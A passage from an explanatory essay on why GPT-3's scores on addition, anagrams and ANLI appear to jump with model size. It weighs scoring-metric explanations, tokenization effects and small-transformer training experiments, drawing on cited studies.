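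OpenAI's record covers eight model sizes instead of four, which allows a stricter test. If the exact-match score on three-digit addition is p^3, where p is the accuracy per digit, then the cube root of each score gives the implied p. About half of all sums of two random numbers below 1,000 have four digits, so the table below also shows fourth roots.

| Digits in the answer | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
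|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| Four | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.95 |

The cube roots rise much more gradually than the raw scores. Their breakthroughness is 25, compared with 321 for the raw scores and 7 for a straight line. They also show improvement among the small models, whose implied accuracy per digit doubles from about 0.1, the level expected from writing digits at random, to 0.21.

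But the curve still bends after 6.7 billion parameters. Up to that size, implied accuracy per digit rises by less than 0.02 with each doubling of the model's size. The next increase in size, slightly less than a doubling, raises it by 0.23.

The full formula can also be checked without deciding how many digits an answer has. Taking logarithms gives −ln(exact match) = k × (c / N)^a, so the number of digits, k, changes the height of the curve but not the exponent a. Between the smallest model and the 6.7-billion one, the scores imply an exponent of about 0.08, which is rough because the smallest model solved only three problems. The exponent is 0.97 between the 6.7-billion and 13-billion models, and 0.93 between the 13-billion model and the full GPT-3. If it had stayed at 0.08, the 13-billion model would have solved about 23 of the 2,000 problems and the full GPT-3 about 54, but they solved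 168 and 1,608. A single power law for the loss on each digit, converted to exact match, therefore does not produce GPT-3's scores.

The smooth account could still be right. The calculation treats all 2,000 sums as equally hard, but random numbers below 1,000 produce some easy ones, such as 300 + 5. If the small models' few right answers came from easy sums, success rates on the other sums could have been rising quickly all along while still too low to detect. Checking this would require many attempts at each sum, and OpenAI reported only totals.

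The formula counts tokens, not digits, and a tokenizer may treat a number such as 123 as one token. For a one-token answer, k is 1, so exact-match accuracy equals p and scoring by exact match doesn't make the jump any sharper.

### Why digit errors are not independent

Multiplying probabilities is only correct if errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that they are not. In 48 + 76, for example, a model that forgets to carry the 1 from the units column gets only the tens digit wrong, while a model that misunderstands the prompt gets every digit wrong. The model also writes from left to right, so it predicts each digit partly from the digits it has already written.

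When errors cluster on the same problems, the cube root of a three-digit exact-match score overestimates accuracy per digit. For example, suppose a model gets all three digits right on half the problems and all three wrong on the rest. Its accuracy per digit and its exact-match score are both 0.5, but the cube root of 0.5 is 0.79.

Assuming that tokens are independent can also overestimate exact match. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) scored small addition models both digit by digit and by exact match. One group of models, facing familiar sums in an unfamiliar three-digit layout, predicted 35.7% of tokens correctly when given the correct tokens before each one. Independence would imply about 1.6% exact match on a four-token answer, but the models scored 0.0%, probably because they often got some positions right but almost never got another right, and a single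 wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong.

The accuracy per digit, p, also falls as sums get longer. The full GPT-3's scores on two-, three-, four- and five-digit addition imply values of 1.00, 0.93, 0.71 and about 0.62. Under the simple formula, all four would be equal. The 13-billion-parameter model's two-digit score implies 0.74 per digit, which would give 41% on three-digit sums, but it scored 8.4%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length in their own tests, but in OpenAI's scores, longer sums have more digits to get wrong and are also harder per digit.

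So the cube roots are an illustration and not a measurement. A real measurement of accuracy per digit needs the models' written answers.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Partial credit also doesn't measure how often the whole answer is right, which is what most people want to know. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, kept the strict marking and increased the number of attempts. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers from the model until r are correct, with r usually 1 or 2. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r / K. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per question, it can detect success rates of around 1 in 100,000.

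Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to predict the success rate of the largest. They assumed the same curve as above, exp(−c × N^−a), and in their most accurate version they fitted it to each question separately. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, they predicted 5.987% for one series and measured 5.990%. Their prediction for the second series was 3% off. On a task of naming a film from emojis, which earlier work had listed as emergent, they predicted 0.31% and measured 0.26%. These models were improving along a predictable curve even at success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect.

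Other tasks did not follow the curve. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-Bench tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them the exponent increased with model size, which they call accelerated emergence. The other three lacked measurements for the smallest models because those models failed in all 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the shapes are uncertain. But the exponent for GPT-3's three-digit addition also rises, from 0.08 to 0.97.

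They also proved a result that counts against the multi-step explanation of such cases. If an answer needs several steps and the success rate on each step follows its own curve of this kind, the exponent for the whole answer can only stay level or fall as models grow. The easy steps improve first, and the hardest step then limits how fast the whole answer improves. Multiplying digit accuracies can make a curve look steep on an ordinary chart, but it can't raise the exponent.

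### The loss on the correct answer

Wei and colleagues had already considered the marking objection in 2022, a year before Schaeffer's paper. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which LaMDA's scores had jumped and measured the loss on the correct answer, which depends on the probability the model gave that answer even when it wrote something else. Three tasks (arithmetic, unscrambling words, and converting phonetic notation into ordinary spelling) required written answers, and the other three were multiple choice.

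On all six tasks, the loss improved among small models whose scores were still at chance, which supports the idea of hidden progress. On the three written tasks, though, the loss curve had a sharp bend at the model size where exact match began to climb quickly. Because the loss changes continuously with every small gain in probability, the marking alone can't have produced the bend.

Wei and colleagues concluded only that loss shows small models improving, but not at what size accuracy will rise. They added that missing partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation of the jumps, since scores also jump on multiple-choice tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right. Scores also jumped on measures that give partial credit for written answers, such as BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues object that BLEU is itself a sharp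 measure. It can give a perfect three-word answer a score of zero because the answer contains no run of four words.

Early drops in loss may also have little to do with the skill being tested. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) followed small models as they learned arithmetic. Their loss had already fallen close to the level expected from guessing digits when they still solved 0 of 200 test problems. A model that has learned that the answer consists of digits, but not which ones, gives each digit a probability of about 0.1, for a loss of about 2.3 per digit. This is much lower than the loss it started with, but the model has only learned the form of the answer, not how to add.

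Word unscrambling has the same ambiguity. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, marked the BIG-Bench version by token edit distance. The distance shrank steadily among the smallest models and then levelled off, and it tracked exact match poorly. Some small models were tens of tokens away from an answer only a few tokens long, so most of their errors must have been surplus text. The early improvement probably came from learning when to stop writing. Wu and Lo also tried a measure based on text similarity, but it too tracked exact match too loosely to be useful. No finer measure has yet shown steady progress at unscrambling itself.

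### ANLI and the wrong answers

An ANLI answer is a single label, so k is 1 and the argument from p^k doesn't apply. Marking still imposes a threshold, because the model earns credit only when the right label is more probable than each of the other two. On one item, a smooth rise in probability produces a sudden change from wrong to right. But across 1,200 items, these changes should come at different model sizes and average out to a gradual rise. A threshold alone therefore doesn't explain why seven models in a row scored one third.

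Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied what else goes into a multiple-choice score. They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and traced how each question is scored. Scoring starts with the log-probability of the right option among everything the model might write. It then takes that option's share of the probability given to the listed options, and finally checks whether that share is the largest.

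At each step, the researchers measured how closely the result for a question tracked training compute. On their main example, a science benchmark, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first step, but only about 40% did at the second. Even fewer did when the measure was accuracy. The pattern was similar on the other benchmarks.

Accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. If the right option on a four-way question has a probability of 0.4, the model is right if the remaining 0.6 is spread evenly and wrong if it all goes to one alternative. The probabilities of right and wrong options often rise together, and for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel out over many questions. The Brier score doesn't help much,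 because it also depends on the wrong options. This qualifies the 2023 result for LaMDA, since a smoother curve is not necessarily more predictable.

ANLI has three labels, and the model's answer is the one with the highest probability. The answer is always right if the correct label has more than half of the probability and always wrong if it has less than a third. Between those values, it depends on how the rest is divided between the other two labels. If the correct label has 0.4, for example, the model is right when the others have 0.3 each and wrong when they have 0.5 and 0.1.

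Suppose a small model gives the right label a probability of 1% and the two wrong labels 2% and 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't labels. A larger model that puts most of its probability on the three labels might give them 20%, 40% and 20%. The loss on the right label falls from 4.6 to 1.6, but the answer is still wrong, and the right label still gets a quarter of the probability assigned to the three labels. Wei and colleagues saw something similar on their three multiple-choice tasks. The log-probabilities of right and wrong options rose together at first, and accuracy improved only when they diverged.

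ANLI is a likely place for one wrong label to attract most of the probability, because its writers kept items on which a model had chosen a particular wrong label. That model was not GPT-3, however, and Brown and colleagues reported GPT-3's accuracy but not its label probabilities, so it is unknown whether the smaller GPT-3 models were slowly moving towards the right labels. Hu and colleagues' repeated-sampling method can't settle this either. They restrict it to tasks where guessing scores zero, because guesses that are right one time in three would hide any small improvement.

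### Opposite trends inside a flat average

A flat average can also conceal changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo tested 56 models on multiple-choice tasks with known jumps, including the BIG-Bench arithmetic test and MMLU, a collection of 14,042 exam questions. For each question they took the right option's share q of the probability on the listed options, and scored it as

score = −(1 − q)²

so that 0 is perfect. They then sorted the questions into ten groups by how badly models below the jump had done on them.

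As models grew, scores on the hardest questions first fell and then recovered, in a U shape. Scores on the easiest questions rose, fell and then rose again. While the two groups moved in opposite directions, the average barely changed. It jumped at roughly the model size where scores on the easiest questions began their final rise.

Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction. One MMLU question asks where heat doesn't flow from unless there is external energy. Small models gave an average probability of 0.29 to the option that would be right if the "doesn't" were removed, and 0.18 to the right one. In their account, a model must learn enough to choose the distracting option before it can learn to choose the right one. They also suggest that overfitting in medium-sized models causes the dip on easy questions, but this is more speculative.

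Some of the pattern may come from the sorting. The smallest models spread their probability fairly evenly, so all groups start close together. As models become more confident, scores fall on the questions they happen to get wrong and rise on the rest, and sorting by those same results would put the two kinds of question in opposite groups. Wu and Lo partly addressed this by sorting three tasks without jumps in the same way, and they did not find the opposing trends.

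Their arithmetic results show that the same models can appear to improve suddenly or gradually, depending on which continuous measure researchers choose. Arithmetic scores still rose sharply under q, but not when the measure was the right option's probability among everything the model might write. The first measure was almost perfectly correlated with accuracy (1.00), and the second slightly less so (0.93).

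Wu and Lo turned the opposing trends into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and uses only models below the jump. It fits one curve to the easy group (a polynomial of degree 5) and another to the hard group (degree 2), extends both to larger models and takes their average:

forecast score = ½ × (easy curve + hard curve)

A straight line relating score to accuracy, also fitted to the small models, then converts the forecast score into accuracy. On MMLU, this method predicted a rise that an ordinary S-curve fitted to accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-curve did reasonably well but did not predict the acceleration.

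Wu and Lo used the full results to locate each jump and cut the data there, which a forecaster who sees only a flat line can't do. The forecasts mostly held up when they moved the cut to earlier models, but the earliest cut they tried was at about two-fifths of the compute at the jump. Higher-degree polynomials forecast badly. For ANLI, the method is useful because it sorts items by difficulty. With GPT-3's answers to each item, someone could check whether the flat line at 33% came from easy items improving while hard ones got worse.

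### Whether the method changed

Finer marking can reveal progress that exact match misses, but a smooth curve doesn't show that a model kept using the same method. Hu and colleagues' explanation for accelerated emergence illustrates this. Suppose a model contains two circuits (parts of the network that each carry out a procedure) for the same task. One works passably in small models and improves slowly, while the other starts out worse but improves fast. If the model succeeds at the rate of the better circuit, its score rises continuously, even at the size where the second circuit overtakes the first. A formula with two such circuits fitted their five curves better than a single power law did, but it also has more adjustable parameters, and they describe their validation as superficial.

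Sudden changes also appear in continuous measures. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts Du and colleagues' finding that some abilities appear once the loss drops below a certain level, whether or not the metric is continuous. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures of a small model's text, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. These results are good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. They are weaker evidence that a model has learned a new method, since it can also improve rapidly at a method it already has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, treats the question of which changes in behaviour reflect changes in mechanism as open.

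*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends doing more than changing the metric before calling a jump in performance real. It says researchers should also separate questions by difficulty, vary the prompt and look inside the model for a mechanism that develops before the score rises. Addition shows why, since a model that has memorised many sums can have the same per-digit accuracy on a test as a model that carries correctly. Their scores differ on other kinds of problems, such as sums with longer numbers. The small models in *MathaMAGICal* added accurately up to the two-digit limit of their training data but scored close to zero beyond it, which re-marking their two-digit answers would not have revealed.

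## Experiments that change how models see digits and letters

Other researchers have changed the tokens instead of rescoring the models' answers, to test whether language models struggle with arithmetic and word puzzles because of how the tokenizer splits numbers and words.

### How byte-pair encoding cuts text

GPT-3 reused GPT-2's tokenizer, which OpenAI built with a text-compression method called byte-pair encoding (BPE). *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes the procedure, which starts with a vocabulary of single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text, adds the most common pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces the pair with that token wherever it occurs. For example, "t" and "h" might merge into "th", and a later round might merge "th" and "e" into "the". The rounds continue until the vocabulary reaches a set size,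 about 50,000 tokens for GPT-2. To split new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

Because merges depend only on how often strings occur, numbers get their own tokens haphazardly. In GPT-3's vocabulary, nearly all multiples of ten are single tokens, including 710, but 711 is not. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) counts 819 single-token numbers between 0 and 999. *Integer tokenization is now much less insane* (2024) shows that GPT-2's tokenizer can split consecutive longer numbers differently: 2249 becomes 2|249, 2250 becomes 22|50, and 2251 becomes 225|1. According to *bpe blues +*, 2.0% of four-digit numbers are one token and 95.7% are two, which leaves 2.3% with three. A space usually joins the token after it, so the same number can also have different tokens at the start of a line and in the middle of a sentence.

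The model receives each token only as an entry number in a list, with no information about its spelling. *StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, where the numbers 2, 20, 200 and 201 are entries 17, 455, 1179 and 667. These entry numbers don't show that 200 and 201 are consecutive or that both begin with a 2, so the model has to learn this from the contexts in which the tokens appear.

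### An addition and an anagram

In the sum 2249 + 2251 = 4500, GPT-2's tokenizer splits the first two numbers into 2|249 and 225|1, as above, and *bpe blues +* gives 4|500 for the answer. A space in front could change these splits. To get 500, the model must add 249 and 251, but 251 is not a token in the problem. Its first two digits are the end of the token 225, and its last digit is a separate token. The sum 2250 + 2250 has the same answer, but each 2250 is split into 22|50, so the model has to line up the pieces differently. A person adding in columns would use the same method for both sums.

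Anagrams break words up even more. One of GPT-3's easier anagrams was "opoepnnt", for "opponent". To see what happens, suppose a tokenizer has learned just these seven merges, in this order:

e+n → en, en+t → ent, o+p → op, o+n → on, op+p → opp, opp+on → oppon, oppon+ent → opponent

On the correctly spelled word, every merge applies and the result is one token. On "opoepnnt", only o+p applies because the other pairs are no longer adjacent, which gives op|o|e|p|n|n|t. GPT-2's real list has tens of thousands of merges and would probably produce some longer pieces from the scramble, but it could never produce the token "opponent", which stands for those letters in that order only. To solve the puzzle, a model must have learned which letters each piece contains and which whole-word token contains the same letters.

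Brown and colleagues noted in the GPT-3 paper that a token covers about 0.7 of a word on average, so the letter puzzles require a model to pull tokens apart as well as move them around.

### Gwern's conjecture

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, went further in a 2020 comment on Finnveden's post: "I think the Arithmetic/Scramble task curves are just due to BPEs." In his view, neither task is hard in itself. Tokens are like a code, and a model has to memorise enough encoded numbers and words before it can decipher them. After that, the task is easy and its score rises sharply. If he is right, Finnveden's "trick" is the same in both tasks and has little to do with adding or unscrambling.

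Gwern suggested that developers could write numbers as separate digits, train on characters instead of BPE tokens, or use BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some merges so that the model trains on the same word split in many ways. He predicted that these changes would make the learning curves much smoother and let much smaller models match the full GPT-3.

Either prediction could be right without the other. If tokenization only delays a skill, removing the tokenization problem would make the jump occur at a smaller model size, but it would be just as steep. If tokenization causes the jump, performance should instead rise gradually with model size.

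### Can small models add when they see digits?

Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, tested this soon after GPT-3 came out. They took a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google model trained on general text, and trained it further on 1,000 additions. They repeated this with the numbers written in different ways, with five training sets for each. With ordinary numerals, T5 barely learned to add two-digit numbers and got no five-digit sums right. With spaces between the digits, so that each was a separate token, it did much better, though accuracy fell to zero by 15 digits. When they also labelled each digit with its place value, writing 832 as "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0", accuracy was close to 100% up to 15 digits.

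The full GPT-3 is about 800 times as large as T5 and got only one in ten five-digit sums right. The comparison favours T5, which was trained on 1,000 sums, while GPT-3 had 50 examples in its prompt. But T5 failed when it was given the same training with ordinary numerals, so the format made the difference.

The number format mattered much less with more training. After training on ten million examples, T5 exceeded 99.9% accuracy on additions of up to 30 digits in almost every format, and got only 2.1% wrong with ordinary numerals. Nogueira and colleagues concluded that a model can learn addition from any format given enough data. This is good evidence that tokenization delays learning addition but doesn't prevent it.

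Singh and Strouse changed the tokens without retraining anything. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every number of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into threes from the left. Singh and Strouse used commas to make the cuts start from the right:

| | Cut from the left | Cut from the right |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 830\|208\|0 | 8\|302\|080 |
| Second number | 352\|945\|6 | 3\|529\|456 |
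| Sum | 118\|315\|36 | 11\|831\|536 |

Cutting numbers into tokens from the right lines up the tokens by place value. On additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%. Familiarity with commas doesn't explain the gain, since symbols such as # and $ worked about as well. Adding commas or spaces without changing the direction of the cuts didn't help, so the gain doesn't come from extra tokens giving the model more room to compute.

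When the sum had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5 did about equally well whether digits were grouped from the left or from the right. When the sum was longer, as in the table, grouping from the left put its tokens one place out of line with the tokens in the problem, and accuracy fell to 8.25%. In nearly every wrong answer, the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. The number of carries made little difference, although carrying makes sums harder for people. A bad grouping of digits can therefore make the model fail at addition it can otherwise do.

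The gap between the two directions was smaller for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, but it widened again for GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume is smaller than GPT-4. They take this as a sign that larger models are better at overcoming awkward tokens. That fits the conjecture, although OpenAI has not published the models' sizes.

Bundling digits together may be a problem only when the token's code doesn't reveal the number. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared several number formats in small models trained from scratch, with 30 million examples of each task. Single digits consistently beat ordinary tokens of up to three digits. A format called BitTokens, which gives each number a single token and derives the token's code from the number's value, did better still and was almost perfect at comparing numbers and at one-step calculations.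 BPE codes don't reveal the number, so the model has to learn each one separately, which becomes harder as the number of codes grows. *Convergent Evolution* trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. Models that read numbers in chunks of three digits learned to represent properties such as whether a number is even, but models with one token for most six-digit numbers did not.

Results from GPT-2 count against part of Gwern's explanation. *Convergent Evolution* tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from GPT-2's internal representation of its token. The classifier scored 99.9 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This version of GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and the same tokenizer as GPT-3. The smallest GPT-3, which is about the same size, got almost no three-digit additions right. A model of that size has therefore probably learned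 something about which digits a single-token number contains, but still can't add. The test covers only the last digit and doesn't show that GPT-2 uses this information in a calculation, but it suggests that addition requires learning more than which digits each token stands for.

Digit tokens don't guarantee success either. *Tokenization and the Arithmetic Cliff*, a small personal project, compared two models that read numbers digit by digit. Qwen2.5, with 500 million parameters, got 90% of three-digit problems right, more than the full GPT-3 had managed on three-digit addition with 350 times the parameters. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, got none right. The project attributes the difference to how much arithmetic was in their training. The prediction about small models is therefore right for numbers in the sense that a small model with digit tokens can match GPT-3, but it also needs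 enough training on arithmetic.

### Knowing the letters and using them

GPT-style models learn a lot about spelling from text that rarely mentions it. In *CUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2024) tested models of 7 to 132 billion parameters on the letters inside their tokens, with four solved examples in the prompt. The models were very good at writing a word with spaces between its letters, and nearly as good at joining spaced letters back into a word. They did much worse at inserting, deleting, replacing or swapping letters.

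Edman and colleagues included a version of each of these tasks with whole words in place of letters, to check that the models understood the instructions. On insertion, Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters, scored up to 72.8 percentage points higher with words than with letters. It could spell the words and follow the instructions, but it often failed to do both together. This is evidence against the claim that the task is straightforward once a model knows how words are spelled, though it is not decisive, because a model may know a spelling well enough to recite it but not well enough to work with it in a single step. Larger models generally did better on CUTE. Vocabulary size had no noticeable effect, but the models also differed in their training data, which could hide an effect.

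Token length does seem to matter for locating letters, since Uzan and Pinter (2026) found in *CharBench* that models are less accurate about a letter's position in a word when the token containing it is longer. In the 2025 version of *CharBench*, the models' average accuracy on counting and locating letters was 50.3%. Such results become outdated quickly. By November 2025, the leading models could count the r's in "strawberry", which earlier models had famously failed to do. However, *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 failing on slight variations, and presents evidence that developers had trained some models on the original question.

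A fairer test of the conjecture changes only the tokens. Sims and colleagues trained four copies of a 50-million-parameter model. One had no training on general text, and the other three trained on the same web text, each with a different tokenization: ordinary BPE, BPE-dropout, or the team's own method, StochasTok. StochasTok starts from ordinary BPE tokens, picks some at random and splits each into two smaller tokens from the same vocabulary, so "example" might appear whole in one passage and as "exam" and "ple" in another. The team then trained all four copies, using ordinary tokens, on word games such as finding which of four words has the most n's.

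The StochasTok model soon became almost perfect. The ordinary BPE model never reached high accuracy, and the BPE-dropout model fell in between. StochasTok helped about as much in a model with 275 million parameters. It also helped GPT-2, an already trained model, which became much better at learning the games after brief extra training with split tokens. The same amount of extra training with ordinary tokens had no effect.

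These games don't include unscrambling, but Edman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and others that does. GPT-3 did poorly at it compared with models that the researchers had trained to keep track of characters. Those models were also trained on the task itself, while GPT-3 was only given examples in its prompt, so the result merely suggests that tracking characters helps.

### How much smaller could the model be?

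Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025), in *The Strawberry Problem*, come closest to measuring how much smaller a model can be if it is given the letters in each token. They invented vocabularies of random "words", each a single token, and trained small models on 19 tasks at once. Twelve tasks involve letters, including reversing a word and restoring one with swapped letters, and seven involve only whole words. Some models had a small extra module that supplied the letters of every token. The table shows how many training steps, in thousands, the models needed before they began to succeed at the letter tasks when each word had four letters. Training stopped after 750,000 steps.

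| Vocabulary | Parameters | Tokens only | Letters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 10M | over 750 | 77 |
| 8,192 | 45M | 180 | 53 |
| 8,192 | 150M | 81 | 20 |
| 16,384 | 10M | over 750 | 110 |
| 16,384 | 45M | 260 | 53 |
| 16,384 | 150M | 110 | 45 |

With tokens only, the model with 150 million parameters needed about as long as the model with 10 million parameters and access to the letters. Cosma and colleagues therefore estimate that access to letters reduces the number of parameters needed by a factor of 15. That factor may well not apply to GPT-3, but if it did, a model of about 12 billion parameters with access to letters would match the full version on the word puzzles.

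The table also shows how a delay in training can appear as a threshold in model size. If all the models with the smaller vocabulary had stopped at 100,000 steps, only the largest of those with tokens only would have begun to succeed, and a chart of their scores against size would be flat and then turn upwards. All three models with letters would already have begun to succeed. The GPT-3 models all trained on the same amount of text, so such delays could have produced some of the flat stretches in their scores.

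The problem is simpler with artificial vocabularies than in real text, where some words are rare and tokens vary in length. Cosma and colleagues also trained on Wikipedia sentences with GPT-2's tokenizer. The model given only tokens did not learn the letters at all during the run, and supplying them helped a great deal. The saving on real text could therefore be larger than 15.

The conjecture leaves out the extra computation needed to process text as characters. Text takes up roughly five times as many tokens when each character is a separate token, and Edman and colleagues estimate that training takes about five times as long. A smaller character-level model that matched GPT-3 on anagrams might therefore have needed more compute to train than its size suggests, and could be worse at other tasks.

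### Later or more sudden?

These experiments all support the claim that tokenization delays arithmetic and letter skills. The evidence that tokenization makes these skills appear suddenly is much weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite.

Sims and colleagues trained 50-million-parameter models on multi-digit addition and tracked their accuracy during training. Accuracy rose slowly and roughly linearly with ordinary BPE, but steeply to nearly 100% with characters or StochasTok. Gwern had predicted the reverse, with a smooth curve for characters and a steep one for ordinary BPE. BPE-dropout, one of his remedies, did no better than ordinary BPE. The character-level model got almost nothing right when the questions were tokenized any other way, whereas the StochasTok model worked with all the tokenizations.

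Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, found a similar pattern on three-digit addition. They trained small models from scratch and varied the tokens in the problem separately from the tokens in the answer. When both used single-digit tokens, the models learned fast in all ten training runs. With one token per number, only some runs succeeded, and accuracy was lower. Digits again made learning quicker and more reliable, but not necessarily more gradual.

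Their explanation concerns how the answer is split into tokens more than how the problem is. A model that writes 578 as three digits gets separate feedback on each, and a random guess at each digit would be right one time in ten. A model that writes 578 as one token has to choose among 1,000 options at once and gets no feedback on which digit was wrong. Models with the same kind of answer tokens had similar training curves, however the problem was tokenized. The final scores support the explanation less clearly. Among the five best versions of each model, average accuracy was 100% with digits throughout and 85.3% with whole numbers throughout, but the two mixed designs were almost level, at 98.9% with whole-number answers and 98.6% with digit answers. Unlike GPT-3, all the models wrote their numbers backwards, units first, which makes carrying easier.

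Cosma and colleagues provide the best evidence on Gwern's side. In their models with tokens only, accuracy on the letter tasks stayed near zero for a long time and then rose abruptly. They explain this with percolation theory, which studies how scattered links join up into a connected network. The model learns links between tokens and letters one at a time. While there are few links, each is an isolated fact. Past a critical number, most of them connect, and the model can apply what it knows to words it has hardly practised. That is close to Gwern's picture of cracking a code. The theory puts the critical point at

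training steps needed ∝ √(V × K)

where V is the number of words in the vocabulary and K is the number of letters in each. Doubling the vocabulary should therefore multiply the delay by 1.41. In the table it does so by 1.44 for the model with 45 million parameters and by 1.36 for the one with 150 million, which is a good match for so simple a formula.

Even so, a theory of when the rise comes doesn't establish that tokens make it abrupt. Cosma and colleagues borrowed the percolation model from research on how networks learn abstract concepts and their properties, which doesn't involve letters. If the model applies in both cases, sudden learning may be common whenever a skill depends on many separate facts. They also scored the tasks by exact match, which can make a rise look more abrupt. They report that supplying the letters makes the skill appear earlier, but they don't claim that it then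 grows gradually.

One of GPT-3's word-scrambling puzzles inserts symbols between letters, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", so the model receives the letters more or less one by one. The full GPT-3 did better on this puzzle than on the other four, as one would expect if tokens are an obstacle. But scores on this puzzle jumped as models grew, while scores rose steadily on the anagrams, where the tokenizer splits the scrambled words unpredictably. If hidden letters caused the jumps, the jump should have appeared on the anagrams instead. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the puzzles differ in other ways, notably in that inserted symbols leave the letters in order.

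Most of the experiments also track accuracy during training, while GPT-3's curves compare finished models of different sizes. Singh and Strouse describe the ideal test as training one model design on the same data with several ways of splitting numbers into tokens. Settling Gwern's claim about smoothness would require doing this at many sizes, from perhaps 100 million parameters to tens of billions, and plotting the scores for each tokenizer. None of the experiments described here did so. Singh and Strouse also point out that a fair comparison is hard to design, because a model that reads three digits per token processes more numbers in the same number of tokens.

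### Why tokens don't explain ANLI

Gwern's comment covers only arithmetic and scrambling, and its reasoning doesn't extend to ANLI. ANLI items are ordinary prose, and the task doesn't require a model to work with the letters inside a word. The answer is one of three common words, so the model doesn't have to assemble it from digits or letters. GPT-3 also used the same tokenizer for its other reading tests, and its scores on most of them improved steadily with size. Awkward number tokens might make it miss a few ANLI items that require comparing dates or quantities, but they can't explain why seven models in a row scored no better than guessing on all the rest.

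## Training experiments on when the skill appears

Small models that read one digit per token learn addition sooner, but their accuracy still rises steeply when they learn it. To find out why, researchers have trained transformers (the type of network GPT-3 is) small enough to retrain hundreds of times and test throughout training.

### Addition from a few thousand examples

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on sums of numbers with up to three digits, using one token per character. When the answers were written in the usual order, accuracy levelled off a little above 85%, even with 10,000 training sums. When the digits of the answer were reversed, as in 128 + 367 = 594, the model went from being unable to add to adding perfectly between 1,000 and 4,000 training sums. There are a million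 pairs of numbers below 1,000, so 4,000 sums cover less than half a percent of them.

Writing the answer in reverse makes each step simple. The units digit of the answer depends on two digits of the problem, and each later digit depends on two more digits and a carry. In the usual order, the model has to begin with the leading digit, which can depend on every digit of the problem. For example, 445 + 554 is 999, but 446 + 554 is 1,000. GPT-3 had to write its answers in the usual order, so Lee's clear jump comes from an easier version of the task.

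To explain the jump, Lee and colleagues compare addition to filling in a table. The sums of 100 numbers with each other form a table with 100 rows and 100 columns. Each of the 10,000 entries is a row number plus a column number, so 200 numbers determine the whole table. Algorithms for completing tables with such a simple structure fail when given too few entries, but fill in nearly everything correctly once given more than a critical number. On two-digit sums, one of these algorithms and the small transformer both became almost perfect at about 1,500 known sums. The jump may come partly from the structure of addition, since an algorithm with no neural network shows it too.

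But the transformer doesn't work like the algorithm. Lee and colleagues removed 500 numbers from the three-digit training sums, which left about half the rows and columns of the table empty. The algorithm can't fill an empty row, but the transformer with reversed answers still correctly answered 100% of sums containing the missing numbers, so it had evidently learned something about digits. When no training number had 5 as its units digit, it correctly answered only 66% of sums containing such numbers.

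Models learned to add from fewer examples when the training data showed the working. They needed 2,000 examples to reach perfect accuracy when the data included each carry, and 1,000 when it spelled out every step. All of these models were the same size, so whether a model of that size could add depended on its training data. None of them did well on sums longer than those in training.

### Right answers long after memorisation

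Lee and colleagues varied the amount of data, but in *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) kept it fixed and trained for much longer. They found that a model can memorise its training examples long before it can answer new ones, and called this delayed generalisation grokking. Their tasks were mostly modular arithmetic, which keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. When that number is 97, for example, 90 + 10 = 3. A network with about 400,000 parameters had to fill in the missing entries in a table of results, where each number was a single token with no visible digits.

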